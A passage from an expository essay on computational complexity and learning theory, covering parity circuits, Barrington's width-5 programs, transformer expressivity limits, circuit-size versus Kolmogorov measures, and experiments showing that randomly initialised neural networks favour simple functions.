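But XOR gives the same answer however the bits are grouped, so they can be combined in pairs: (1 XOR 0) XOR (1 XOR 1) = 1 XOR 0 = 1. For n = 1,024, the first round combines 512 pairs, the next 256, and after ten rounds one bit remains. The tree has 1,023 XOR gates, as many as the chain, but a depth of 10 instead of 1,023. Built from AND, OR and NOT gates, it has 4,092 gates and a depth of 30. A machine that works through the tree level by level needs more memory than the loop, because it has to hold 512 intermediate bits after the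 first round, while the loop holds one.

Neurons can also add up many inputs at once, which allows a much flatter solution. Let z be the number of 1s among the relevant bits. Then

parity = relu(z) − 2 relu(z − 1) + 2 relu(z − 2) − 2 relu(z − 3) + …

with one term for each relevant bit. Each new term turns the slope around, so the sum zigzags between 0 and 1. For a hidden subset of 10 bits, ten neurons in a single hidden layer are enough.

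The same tree works for every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once, from left to right, and changes state by a fixed table. An automaton for parity needs two states. Each input symbol maps states to states, and the tree combines these maps in pairs, just as it combines bits for parity. The circuit's depth therefore grows only as log n.

### What two or three bits of memory can do

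A branching program is a standard model of computing with very little memory. It has a fixed number of states w, called its width, and a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and uses its value to choose between two tables, each of which maps every state to a next state. The final state determines the answer. The program keeps only its current state between instructions, and storing that state takes log₂ w bits. It can read the input bits in any order and more than once.

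A branching program of width 2 can compute hidden-subset parity with one instruction for each member of S. Each instruction swaps the two states if its input bit is 1. One bit of memory is enough in this model because the program's place in the list of instructions doesn't count as memory. A loop that applied the same rule at every step would also need a counter to tell which positions belong to S, and counting to n takes about log₂ n bits.

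In the 1980s David Barrington proved that every function that has a circuit of depth d also has a branching program of width 5 and length at most 4^d. If the depth grows as log n, the length is polynomial in n, that is, at most a fixed power of n. Conversely, the tree of maps turns any width-5 program of polynomial length into a circuit of logarithmic depth. Width-5 programs of polynomial length, which use about 2.3 bits of memory, therefore compute exactly the functions with log-depth circuits, a class called NC1. This class includes deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1, which seems to require a running count.

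The proof uses shuffles. Picture a token on one of five places, and two ways of moving it: σ sends 1→2→3→4→5→1, and τ sends 1→3→5→4→2→1. To compute a AND b, the program has four instructions:

1. If a is 1, apply σ.
2. If b is 1, apply τ.
3. If a is 1, undo σ.
4. If b is 1, undo τ.

If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel and the token ends where it began. If both are 1, the moves don't cancel, because the result of applying σ and τ depends on their order, and a token that starts on place 1 ends on place 3. The combined shuffle is again a single cycle through all five places, so it can replace σ in a larger program. One can then replace the step "apply σ if a is 1" with a program that applies σ exactly when some smaller circuit outputs 1. Each extra level of the circuit makes the program at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d needs a program of length at most 4^d. The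 construction fails with four or fewer places, because everything cancels after a few levels of nesting.

A circuit of depth 20 can turn into a program that uses little memory but has 4^20, or about a trillion, instructions. A small working memory is therefore weak evidence that a function is simple, unless the program is also short.

A problem closely related to Barrington's construction is now a standard test for AI architectures. The task is to find the combined effect of a list of n shuffles of five objects, like tracking five cups as someone moves them around a table. Each shuffle comes from *A5*, the set of 60 shuffles that can be made with an even number of swaps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses the known result that this task is complete for NC1, which means every problem in NC1 can be translated into it by very simple rewiring.

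### Recurrent networks and one-pass transformers

A recurrent network whose hidden state consists of d numbers of p bits each can be in at most 2^(dp) states, so it is a finite automaton whatever its weights. It cannot check for balanced brackets at every depth of nesting, because with enough open brackets two different counts must lead to the same state. With 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, though, there are 2^16,000 possible states, far more than are needed to count the open brackets in any real text. A more practical limit is that such a network can't repeat back an arbitrary string of more than 16,000 bits after reading it once. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine by storing the whole tape in the digits of one number, but this requires unlimited precision, which no physical computer has.

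A transformer works on all positions of a text in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so a transformer that answers in one pass performs the same number of consecutive stages whatever the length of the text.

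Networks of fixed size are naturally compared with threshold circuits. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when their weighted sum reaches a certain value. TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits compute with constant depth and a polynomial number of gates. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a one-pass transformer can compute lies in TC0 if its numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. This is because attention mostly adds up long lists of numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth.

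Parity is within this limit. The zigzag formula counts the 1s and then treats odd and even counts differently, and threshold gates can do the same in two layers. Sorting is also in TC0, as are adding and multiplying long numbers. Following the five cups is probably outside TC0, because it seems to need a depth that grows with the number of moves. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) builds an example of inherently sequential computation from two shuffles. Its argument that TC0 circuits fail on this example holds only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

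### Reasoning steps as time, the context window as memory

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token (a word or piece of a word) they write becomes input for the next pass, so the number of consecutive stages grows with the length of the reasoning. A model could solve parity by writing the running parity after each bit. According to earlier work summarised in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025), a chain of thought of polynomial length lets a transformer solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

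Those earlier constructions needed a bigger model or higher-precision numbers for longer inputs. Li and Wang keep both fixed and lengthen only the context window, which is the recent text that the model can read. They simulate a Post machine, which has a finite table of rules and a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and each token represents a symbol together with a machine state. Attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and the feed-forward part looks up the rule and produces the next token. The new token then enters the window and the oldest one drops out, as in a queue. Only the formula that marks the oldest position changes for a longer input.

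A queue can hold the tape of a Turing machine, but a single move may require cycling through the whole tape, so a run of t steps on s cells takes on the order of t × s tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last s tokens and computing each new one from them. Up to constant factors, a transformer with a window of s tokens can therefore solve exactly the same problems as a Turing machine with s memory cells. This equivalence requires s to be at least the input length n, because the input has to fit in the window. It therefore can't distinguish parity, which needs one bit of working memory, from a task that needs n bits.

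For a million steps on a thousand cells, the first construction needs about a billion tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, cut the cost to about s^c tokens per step with the same window. The exponent c can be as small as one likes if the model has enough heads and layers. With c = 0.1 the billion falls to about two million, leaving constants aside. Other constructions trade the resources differently:

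- *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) needs only on the order of t tokens and uses weights with three possible values, but the number of layers grows as log t.
- *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) simulates a machine closer to a real computer, which can jump to any memory address, in about t × log²(n + t) tokens. The width of the network has to grow slowly with n + t.
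- *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) runs the same layers L times over, which shrinks the window to about s/L tokens. The rest of the memory moves into hidden values that the model stores between tokens.

A window can be much shorter than the reasoning that passes through it. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that any computation of t steps can be simulated with about √(t log t) memory, which for a million steps is roughly 4,500 cells, ignoring constant factors. For machines with a single tape, a proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results produced by an internal OpenAI model, lowers the exponent from one half to two fifths. These simulations use less memory but take much more time.

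A fixed context window limits how much extra reasoning can add. Some systems summarise the text when the window fills up and continue from the summary. *Position* (2026) proves that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed window that works this way uses constant memory in total, so it is still a finite automaton. The limit is large for current models, since a window of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 million bits.

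### Which of these limits have proofs?

Some of these limits are theorems, while others depend on the widely held but unproved belief that certain classes of circuits differ.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A recurrent network of finite precision is a finite automaton | Proved |
| A one-pass transformer with log-precision numbers stays within TC0 | Proved |
| A window of s tokens equals s memory cells, for s ≥ n | Proved |
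| A one-pass transformer can't follow five shuffled cups | Only if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Reasoning of polynomial length solves problems that one pass can't | Only if TC0 ≠ P |

The last row may be surprising, since it seems obvious that a model gains from writing out its work. There is a proof of a weaker statement, that some problems require a chain of thought if its window can grow polynomially and its length has no limit. One-pass transformers need only logarithmic memory to simulate, and by the space hierarchy theorem a machine with much more memory can solve strictly more problems. But the theorem doesn't provide an everyday example such as the cups.

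AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 equals NC1. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) listed superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits as a central open problem, and the theory results OpenAI released in October include no such bound. OpenAI did prove that [random choices add nothing to what a machine with logarithmic memory can decide], and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of this result.

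The November proofs that VP ≠ VNP, by Anthropic and OpenAI, are closer in spirit. They show that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. But such circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that the result does not imply that the corresponding Boolean classes differ and provides no technique for proving that they do.

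For ordinary Boolean circuits, the known lower bounds are still tiny. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication also contains a bound for element distinctness, deciding whether all items in a list differ. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, this bound is the first to grow faster than the length of the list, by a power of log n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked translation of the bound to circuits with two-input gates. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that constant-depth threshold circuits for the cups problem need more gates than any polynomial in n.

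The natural proofs barrier is one obstacle to proving that a class of circuits is weak. Many such proofs would also yield a test that distinguishes the class's functions from random ones. If secure cryptography is possible within the class, no efficient test of that kind exists. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, expects the VP ≠ VNP proofs to escape this barrier because they end in diagonalisation, which constructs a function that differs from every candidate in turn. Nobody has yet made this method work against TC0.

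### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

In all these constructions, someone who already knows the function or the program chooses the weights. Li and Wang observe that their fixed-size transformer could even run Levin search, which tries all programs in parallel. That shows how much such a network can express, but gives no reason to think that SGD would find those weights. Abbe and Sandon make the same distinction for learning in general. If the starting weights may depend on the target function, they can be set to compute it without any learning.

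Parity is much easier to compute than to learn. Anyone who knows the subset can easily write down the weights of the ten-neuron solution, but SGD has to find them from labelled examples. Abbe and Sandon also cite a theorem by Ran Raz showing that small size alone can prevent learning. A network with far fewer than n²/log n connections can't learn parities from a polynomial number of examples, even though a two-layer network of that size can compute any of them.

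## Is finding a small circuit the same as compressing the data?

The case for seeing gradient descent as program search switches between two measures of simplicity, program length and circuit size. Solomonoff's theory gives more weight to shorter programs, while a network of limited size can only implement a small circuit. To compare the two measures, we can write a function on n bits as its truth table, the string of its 2^n outputs in a fixed order. A program compresses the function if it prints this string and is much shorter than the string. A circuit computes the function if it takes a position in the string as input and outputs the bit at that position.

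A small circuit always gives a fairly short program, which consists of the list of gates and a loop that evaluates them at every position. For 1,000 gates, the list takes about 21,500 bits, plus the loop. A short program doesn't always give a small circuit, because it may run for a very long time.

### An example in each direction

There are 2^1,048,576 functions on 20 bits. The earlier count of (3T²)^T gives fewer than 2^940,000 circuits with up to 30,000 gates, so almost every function on 20 bits needs more gates than that. A program could go through the truth tables in alphabetical order, try every circuit of up to 30,000 gates on each, and print the first table that no circuit matches. This program would fit on a page, so the table it prints has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few thousand bits, even though the function needs more than 30,000 gates. The program can be short because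 it searches by brute force, and it may have to try about 10^283,000 circuits on a single table.

Some researchers think everyday data has a milder form of this property. The logical depth of a piece of data is the running time of the shortest program that produces it. Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, conjecture that most real data has a large logical depth, even for a computer with many processors. Their examples are fractals, simple cellular automata with chaotic behaviour, and an organism that takes months to grow from a few megabits of DNA. They also point to networks that kept improving as layers were added, up to 1,200. This is weak evidence about the data, since extra layers also add weights and can make training easier.

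The opposite gap appears when one program has to handle inputs of every length. Suppose the function for length n ignores its input and outputs 1 if the nth program in some fixed list eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. Two gates are enough for each n, because the output is constant. But no program computes the function for every n, since such a program would solve the halting problem. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) explains such gaps by noting that the circuits for different input lengths don't have to be related.

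### Charging for time and memory

The two measures come closer together if a program has to pay for its running time. Leonid Levin, who also invented Levin search, proposed the measure

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, where the program p prints x in t steps.

Doubling the running time costs one bit. Levin search finds x in about 2^(Kt(x) + 1) steps. For comparison with circuits, however, Kt charges too little for time. A run of a million steps adds only 20 bits to Kt, while a circuit that reproduces the run may need millions of gates. Eric Allender introduced a stricter measure:

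KT(x) is the smallest value of |p| + t such that the program p, given any position i, outputs the ith bit of x within t steps.

KT adds a full bit for every step, but the program never has to print the whole string. For example, the parity of 10 hidden bits among 100 has a truth table with 2^100 entries, so printing it adds at least 100 bits to Kt. For KT, the program only has to store the 44 bits that specify the subset, look up those ten input bits and compute their parity.

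Allender and his co-authors proved that KT and circuit size are each at most a fixed power of the other, apart from a small factor for the length of the index i. One half of the proof turns a circuit into a program that stores the gates and evaluates them in time polynomial in the number of gates. The other half turns a run of t steps into a circuit with on the order of t² gates.

A polynomial gap between KT and circuit size is large for learning theory. A KT of 1,000 could correspond to a circuit of a million gates, and with 300,000 examples, the counting bound is informative at 1,000 gates but useless at a million. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, suspect that the two measures capture different ideas, because closer agreement would be quite a coincidence.

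Two further measures charge for working memory. In both, p again outputs any requested bit of x, and s is the number of bits of memory it uses:

KS(x) = the smallest value of |p| + s

KB(x) = the smallest value of |p| + 2^s

KS allows very long runs, because a machine with s bits of memory can go through about 2^s different states before it repeats itself. KS therefore suits a transformer with a fixed context window and no limit on the length of its reasoning. KB counts all of those states. Each state can become one node of a branching program, so KB agrees with branching-program size up to a polynomial. Hidden-subset parity with ten relevant bits needs only 20 nodes, two for each instruction. Barrington's five-state programs are large by this measure because of their trillion instructions.

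The memory-bounded measures show how much of a function's simplicity depends on long running time. A small KB implies a small circuit, and a small circuit implies a small KS, with at most a polynomial increase each time. Most theorists expect both converses to fail, but nobody has proved it.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a function's complete truth table and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. MCSP belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, because one can run a proposed circuit on every row of the table. Whether it is also NP-complete has been open since the early 1970s. Levin reportedly delayed publishing his founding work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include a proof that MCSP is NP-complete.

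A fast algorithm for MCSP seems very unlikely. Murray and Williams point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that it would rule out pseudorandom functions. These are functions with small circuits, each built around a secret key, that no efficient test can tell apart from random functions. A fast MCSP solver could tell them apart, because random functions almost never have small circuits. But a proof that MCSP is NP-complete also seems far off. Kabanets and Cai argued in *Circuit minimization problem* (2000) that such a proof would imply strong lower bounds on the circuit size of functions computable in exponential time, and nobody knew how to prove those bounds.

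Theorists have had more success with variants. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) lists NP-hardness proofs for some restricted types of circuit, for functions with several output bits, and for partial functions, whose truth tables have blanks. The last case matters most for learning, because training examples fill in only some entries of the table and the task is to find a small circuit that fits those entries. Rahul Ilango first proved this case hard in 2020, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. A later proof uses a randomised translation between problems and does not rely on this hypothesis.

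That mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. The refutation removed the basis for some other hardness results, including those for circuits without NOT gates in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026). Fortnow cautions in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that statements derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

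For complete truth tables, the question still seems to be open. Carmosino and colleagues examined whether parity could help extend Ilango's 2020 argument to this case, but the problem that would have to be hard turned out to have a fast algorithm. The best evidence for NP-completeness may be Ilango's proof, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (2023), for an idealised setting in which computations can consult a shared random function. The October list of theory results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* has no entry on MCSP. Nobody has proved outright that MCSP lacks a fast algorithm either. Such a proof would imply P ≠ NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on Computational Complexity. He remarks that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of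 network weights fails on some NP problem.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The result for partial functions makes it very unlikely that any efficient method, including SGD, finds the smallest circuit for every data set. It doesn't rule out an efficient method that finds the smallest circuit for photographs and text, or one that finds a circuit a few times larger than necessary.

### A prior made of circuits

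We can also use circuit size to define a prior without addressing how to search for circuits. Wyeth and Sturtivant follow Solomonoff but draw random circuits instead of random programs. In the version they had in mind, one picks a size g with probability 2^(−(g+1)), then picks a random circuit from those with g NAND gates. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1.) The prior probability of a function is the chance that the chosen circuit computes it. A function therefore has a high prior probability if a small circuit computes it, and a higher one if many small circuits do.

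They claim that a prior over circuits has two advantages over Solomonoff's prior. First, it doesn't require choosing a universal machine. That choice can change a single function's Kolmogorov complexity by any amount, since one can design a machine on which any given function has a one-bit program. Changing the type of gate has a much smaller effect. For example, rewriting AND, OR and NOT gates as NANDs at most triples a circuit's size. Second, circuits always halt, so one can approximate the prior to any accuracy by listing them.

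The first advantage is only partial. The probabilities for the different sizes are still a free choice, which Wyeth and Sturtivant compare to the choice of universal machine. The choice of allowed gates can also change the size by a factor of three or four, which matters a great deal when the size appears in an exponent. For example, the parity of ten bits takes 9 gates if exclusive-or counts as one gate, and 36 if every gate must be a NAND.

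They also prove a guarantee for a simpler predictor, which reads the truth table in order and always uses the smallest circuit that fits the entries so far. When it gets an entry wrong, no circuit of the current size fits all the entries so far, so the minimum size rises by at least one gate. The predictor therefore makes at most 36 errors on a function with a 36-gate circuit, even if the table has 2^100 entries. This count excludes ties, where equally small circuits disagree about the next entry. The proven limit on the number of ties is much weaker.

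Bushnaq's argument about free bits suggests a different prior, in which every circuit up to some size limit is equally likely. Kaarel Hänni, who raised the parity objection to Bushnaq's slides, asks in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* whether this uniform prior behaves like one that favours small circuits. He suspects that the resemblance could fail without a careful setup. It might hold only up to some size limit, or depend on how one describes the circuits.

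Half of the answer is easy to calculate for one natural setup. Draw an ordered list of T gates at random, using the same kinds of gates as in the counting bound and letting each gate read only earlier wires, then choose one gate at random as the output. If a function on n bits has a circuit with g gates, the first g gates of the list form that circuit with probability at least (3(n + g)²)^(−g), and the output is the right gate with probability 1/T, whatever the remaining gates are. For the 36-gate parity on 100 bits, this gives a prior probability of at least 2^(−578) when T is 1,000, and at least 2^(−588) when T is a million. So a function with a small circuit keeps a reasonable share of the prior probability even when the limit on the number of gates is very high.

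The other half is harder. In Solomonoff's theory, a string has a high prior probability only if it has a short program. Hänni's correspondence would need a similar result for circuits, to rule out functions that have no small circuit but a huge number of large ones.

### Data that no small model can compress

A language model μ assigns a probability μ(x) to the data x. We can therefore describe x by first describing the model and then using about log₂(1/μ(x)) more bits to pick out x. Fortnow points out that standard training minimises only the second part. The length of the first part depends mostly on the number of weights, which the engineer fixes in advance.

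He treats a trained model as a polynomial-size circuit that computes the probability of each next bit and never gives an outcome a probability too close to zero. The weights are extra information built into the circuit for one input length. He estimates that current models have about a trillion weights for a window of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is between the square and the cube of the window length.

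Suppose the data comes from a cryptographic generator that stretches a random 256-bit key into a million bits. The shortest program for these bits contains little more than the key and the generator, so ideal compression saves nearly a million bits. Fortnow proved that a small model can save almost no bits. Any small model that fits the generator's output at least as well as a model of fair coin tosses must be almost identical to the coin-toss model.

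His proof compares two averages of a function f, where f(x) is the logarithm of the ratio of the string x's coin-toss probability to μ(x). Averaged over the generator's outputs, f is at most zero, because μ fits those outputs at least as well as the coin-toss distribution does. Averaged over true coin tosses, f equals the divergence between the coin-toss distribution and μ, which is never negative. A polynomial-size circuit can compute f, so the two averages must be almost equal, or else f would distinguish the generator's outputs from true coin tosses. The divergence is therefore close to zero.

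The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, and it holds for any training method. On this kind of data, the best small model and the shortest program make completely different predictions.

### Does the theory justify a preference for simplicity?

In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory gives a reason to prefer any particular measure of simplicity. The method succeeds in the long run because it gives every computable source positive weight, and any other prior with this property succeeds too. One could reverse the order of preference among the first billion programs and still converge. Sterkenburg adds that generating the programs with a biased coin yields the same family of priors, although a program's probability then no longer depends only on its length.

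Advocates often answer that real learning systems approximate the ideal. He replies that any computable predictor, good or bad, counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam also shows that a computable predictor can't have the ideal's universal reliability. For any such predictor, one can construct a sequence by running it and always choosing the next bit to be the one it assigns the lower probability. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on this sequence, although the sequence is computable. If the predictor is a neural network that keeps training as it goes, the program that generates the sequence is barely longer than the network's own code and needs only slightly more computation.

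The best reply uses regret, which is the extra loss a learner suffers compared with some rival predictor. If a learner averages over many predictors and gives predictor i the initial weight w(i), then on every sequence

loss of the average − loss of predictor i ≤ log₂(1/w(i))

where the loss is the total of log₂(1/probability given to the actual bit). The reason is that the average always gives the data at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives it. The bound needs no assumption about where the data comes from, and it makes the weights matter. With the uniform prior over lists of 1,000 gates, the learner's total loss on hidden-subset parity is at most 578 bits. With equal weights on all functions of 100 bits, the limit would be 2^100 bits, which is no help.

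I don't think this reply fully answers Sterkenburg. The bound guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the predictors it favours, and it can't favour many of them because the weights add up to at most 1. Suppose we fix a random function r and give each function f the weight that the circuit prior gives to f XOR r. The same bound holds for this new prior, yet every function it favours looks random. Only facts about the data can make the original prior the better choice. Sterkenburg similarly thinks it is worth knowing that a neural network prefers functions that compress well, but that researchers then have to find out which kinds of data suit that preference.

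## Do random weights favour simple functions, and does training inherit the preference?

To measure which functions a network favours before training, researchers draw all its weights at random, record the function it computes, and repeat this many times. The fraction of draws that give a function f is its prior probability P(f). Under the middle version of the program-search claim, simple functions should come up far more often than if all functions were equally likely. This measurement doesn't show whether SGD ends at the same functions, and researchers disagree about that.

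### The padding argument

Bushnaq's comparison of a 10-bit and a 30-bit function follows from a general count. Take a universal machine whose programs all have L bits. Suppose that k bits are enough to specify f, and that they end with an instruction to ignore everything after them. The other L − k bits are padding and can take any values, so at least 2^(L−k) of the 2^L programs compute f:

share of f ≥ 2^(L−k) / 2^L = 2^(−k)

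Each extra bit that f needs halves this guaranteed share. L drops out, so allowing longer programs doesn't dilute it.

A network has no instruction that makes it ignore the rest of its weights, so the argument carries over only if fixing relatively few weights can switch off the unused parts in some other way. In a network with one hidden layer, setting a neuron's outgoing weight to zero switches it off. Suppose such a network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and that each of its 102,001 weights and constants is a whole number drawn evenly from the 16 values between −9 and 6. The zigzag formula for the parity of ten hidden bits uses ten neurons, which fixes 1,020 of these numbers. Switching off the other 990 neurons fixes their outgoing weights, and the output constant must also be fixed, which brings the total to 2,011. The remaining numbers can take any of the 16 values, so the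 share of weight settings that compute this parity is at least 16^(−2,011), or 2^(−8,044). A function that needed every number to be exactly right would have a share of 2^(−408,004).

The counting argument gives a weaker guarantee for networks than for programs, because each additional neuron needs a zero weight of its own. With a million hidden neurons, the guaranteed share of weight settings that compute the same parity falls to about 2^(−4,000,000). Real-valued weights add a further difficulty, since a random draw practically never gives an exact zero. The argument then works only if small changes in the weights leave every output on the correct side of the threshold between 0 and 1, so that the weights computing f fill a region of weight space rather than isolated points. The random draw must also land in such regions reasonably often, which depends on how large the weights typically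 are.

A bound in the opposite direction needs much weaker assumptions. Give each function a code of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so that common functions get short codes. A program that contains a description of the network and of the rule for drawing weights can reconstruct the whole codebook and look up f. So K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c is the length of that description, and therefore

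P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Any function with a large share must have a short program, but a function with a short program can still have a share far below this limit. The bound is also uninformative for very small functions, because c can easily be longer than the function's entire truth table, so the shares have to be measured.

*Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) argues that we should not expect random weights to produce every function with equal probability, because they construct functions through a process, and such processes rarely make all possible results equally likely. The paper also notes that the early experiments came without a rigorous proof of the bias.

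### Seven input bits

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis ran the basic experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their network takes seven bits and returns one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If every function were equally likely, one could draw millions without seeing a repeat.

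In the experiment, some functions came up again and again, and they were simple ones. Since nobody can compute K, the three researchers used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind zip files, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads the string from left to right. The probabilities followed

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

with constants a and b. Like the theoretical bound, this is a ceiling, and some simple functions lie well below it.

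The team's later work used a deeper network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, took ten layers of 40 neurons and drew the weights 100 million times. They compared the results with Zipf's law, under which the function in rank r, counting from the most common, has probability

1 / (128 × ln 2 × r), or about 1.1% / r

The factor 128 × ln 2 makes the probabilities of all 2^128 functions add up to 1. Under this law, the million most common functions account for about 16% of all draws, though they are a tiny fraction of all functions. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the priors of many architectures follow the same law. However, 100 million draws are only enough to measure probabilities above about one in 100 million, which here covers roughly the million most common functions.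 For individual functions beyond those, the curve is an extrapolation.

The exact rate at which probability falls with complexity matters a great deal, because there are far more complicated functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has probability 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so a random draw is about a thousand times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20. The draw will then nearly always give a complicated function, even though each simple function is still more likely than each complicated one.

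It is less clear what kind of simplicity random weights favour. In 2019, Mingard and other co-authors proved a theorem about the smallest case, a single neuron with random weights and no constant. Of the 128 possible inputs, the number it labels 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. A function chosen uniformly at random would almost always label between 45 and 83 of them 1. So part of the preference is for lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same label. Their output strings compress well, and compressed length doesn't distinguish this kind of simplicity from the kind that comes from a short rule. The same paper found that, among functions with equally many 1s, the less complex ones often came up more, so lopsidedness doesn't account for the whole effect.

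Mingard's thesis gives another example in which the network's measure of simplicity differs from circuit size. The example is a simplified network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to formulas in disjunctive normal form, meaning an OR of several ANDs. Random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas of this type, which counts against parity. For ten bits, parity's formula needs a separate AND for each of the 512 inputs with an odd number of 1s, whereas the ordinary circuit has 36 gates.

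### From order to chaos

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't prove that the preference for simple functions causes good predictions, because some other feature of neural networks could be responsible. Ideally, one would test this by weakening the preference in an otherwise unchanged network and seeing whether its predictions get worse.

Mingard and colleagues found a way to do this with tanh, an S-shaped function that neurons can use in place of relu. A number σ_w sets the typical size of the random weights. In the ordered regime, where σ_w is small, two slightly different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, and the network usually gives them the same label. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is large, small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated labels. In the formula above, a is about 1 in the ordered regime and less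 than 1 in the chaotic one. With relu, changing σ_w hardly affects the preference.

Even at σ_w = 8, the team estimates that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. With a prior close to Zipf's law, the most common function is about 10^36 times as likely as the average one. The weaker preference at σ_w = 8 doesn't offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity, so random weights mostly produce complicated functions. At σ_w = 1, all levels of complexity are about equally likely.

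The team then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs with a variant of SGD, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all its training examples, and tested them on the other 64. They trained from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions (2^64) fit the training examples, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the chaotic one with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 network typically found functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically found more complicated ones. The gap closed as the targets became more complicated, and both networks did badly on very complicated targets.

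In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every trained function above a complexity limit. For a learner with no preference, the test error rose linearly as they raised the limit, roughly in line with the counting bound. The error of the σ_w = 1 network barely changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, because the network rarely found the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In ten thousand samples, the chaotic network produced no solutions with a complexity below about 70, and the ordered network produced none above about 70.

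They could also predict these results without training anything. As in the counting bound, a function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this by the prior gives, for each level of complexity,

P(K after seeing the data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where ε(K) is the error of the best functions at that level, and the researchers averaged the second factor over the best five. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. For three targets and several sizes of training set, the formula gave roughly the distributions that SGD produced, for both values of σ_w.

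Changing σ_w affects the course of training as well as the prior, because a network that starts with large weights can often fit the data while changing them relatively little. But the formula contains no information about training, so its success is some evidence that the prior accounts for most of the effect.

A similar pattern appeared for images, using 1,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks did worse on new images as σ_w or the number of layers grew. Replacing a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complicated, shrank the advantage of the ordered networks. These tasks are too large for the full calculation, so the only evidence here is that the results resemble those of the seven-bit case.

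### What the referees objected to

The referees' reports, published in the journal's *Peer Review File*, show how differently specialists read the experiment. One referee called a ten-layer network with seven input bits "extremely unrealistic" and suggested that the title mention only such networks. The researchers answered that physicists learned about magnetism from similarly simplified models. They added that the network can represent all 2^128 functions and easily overfits, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results, but the referee was not persuaded.

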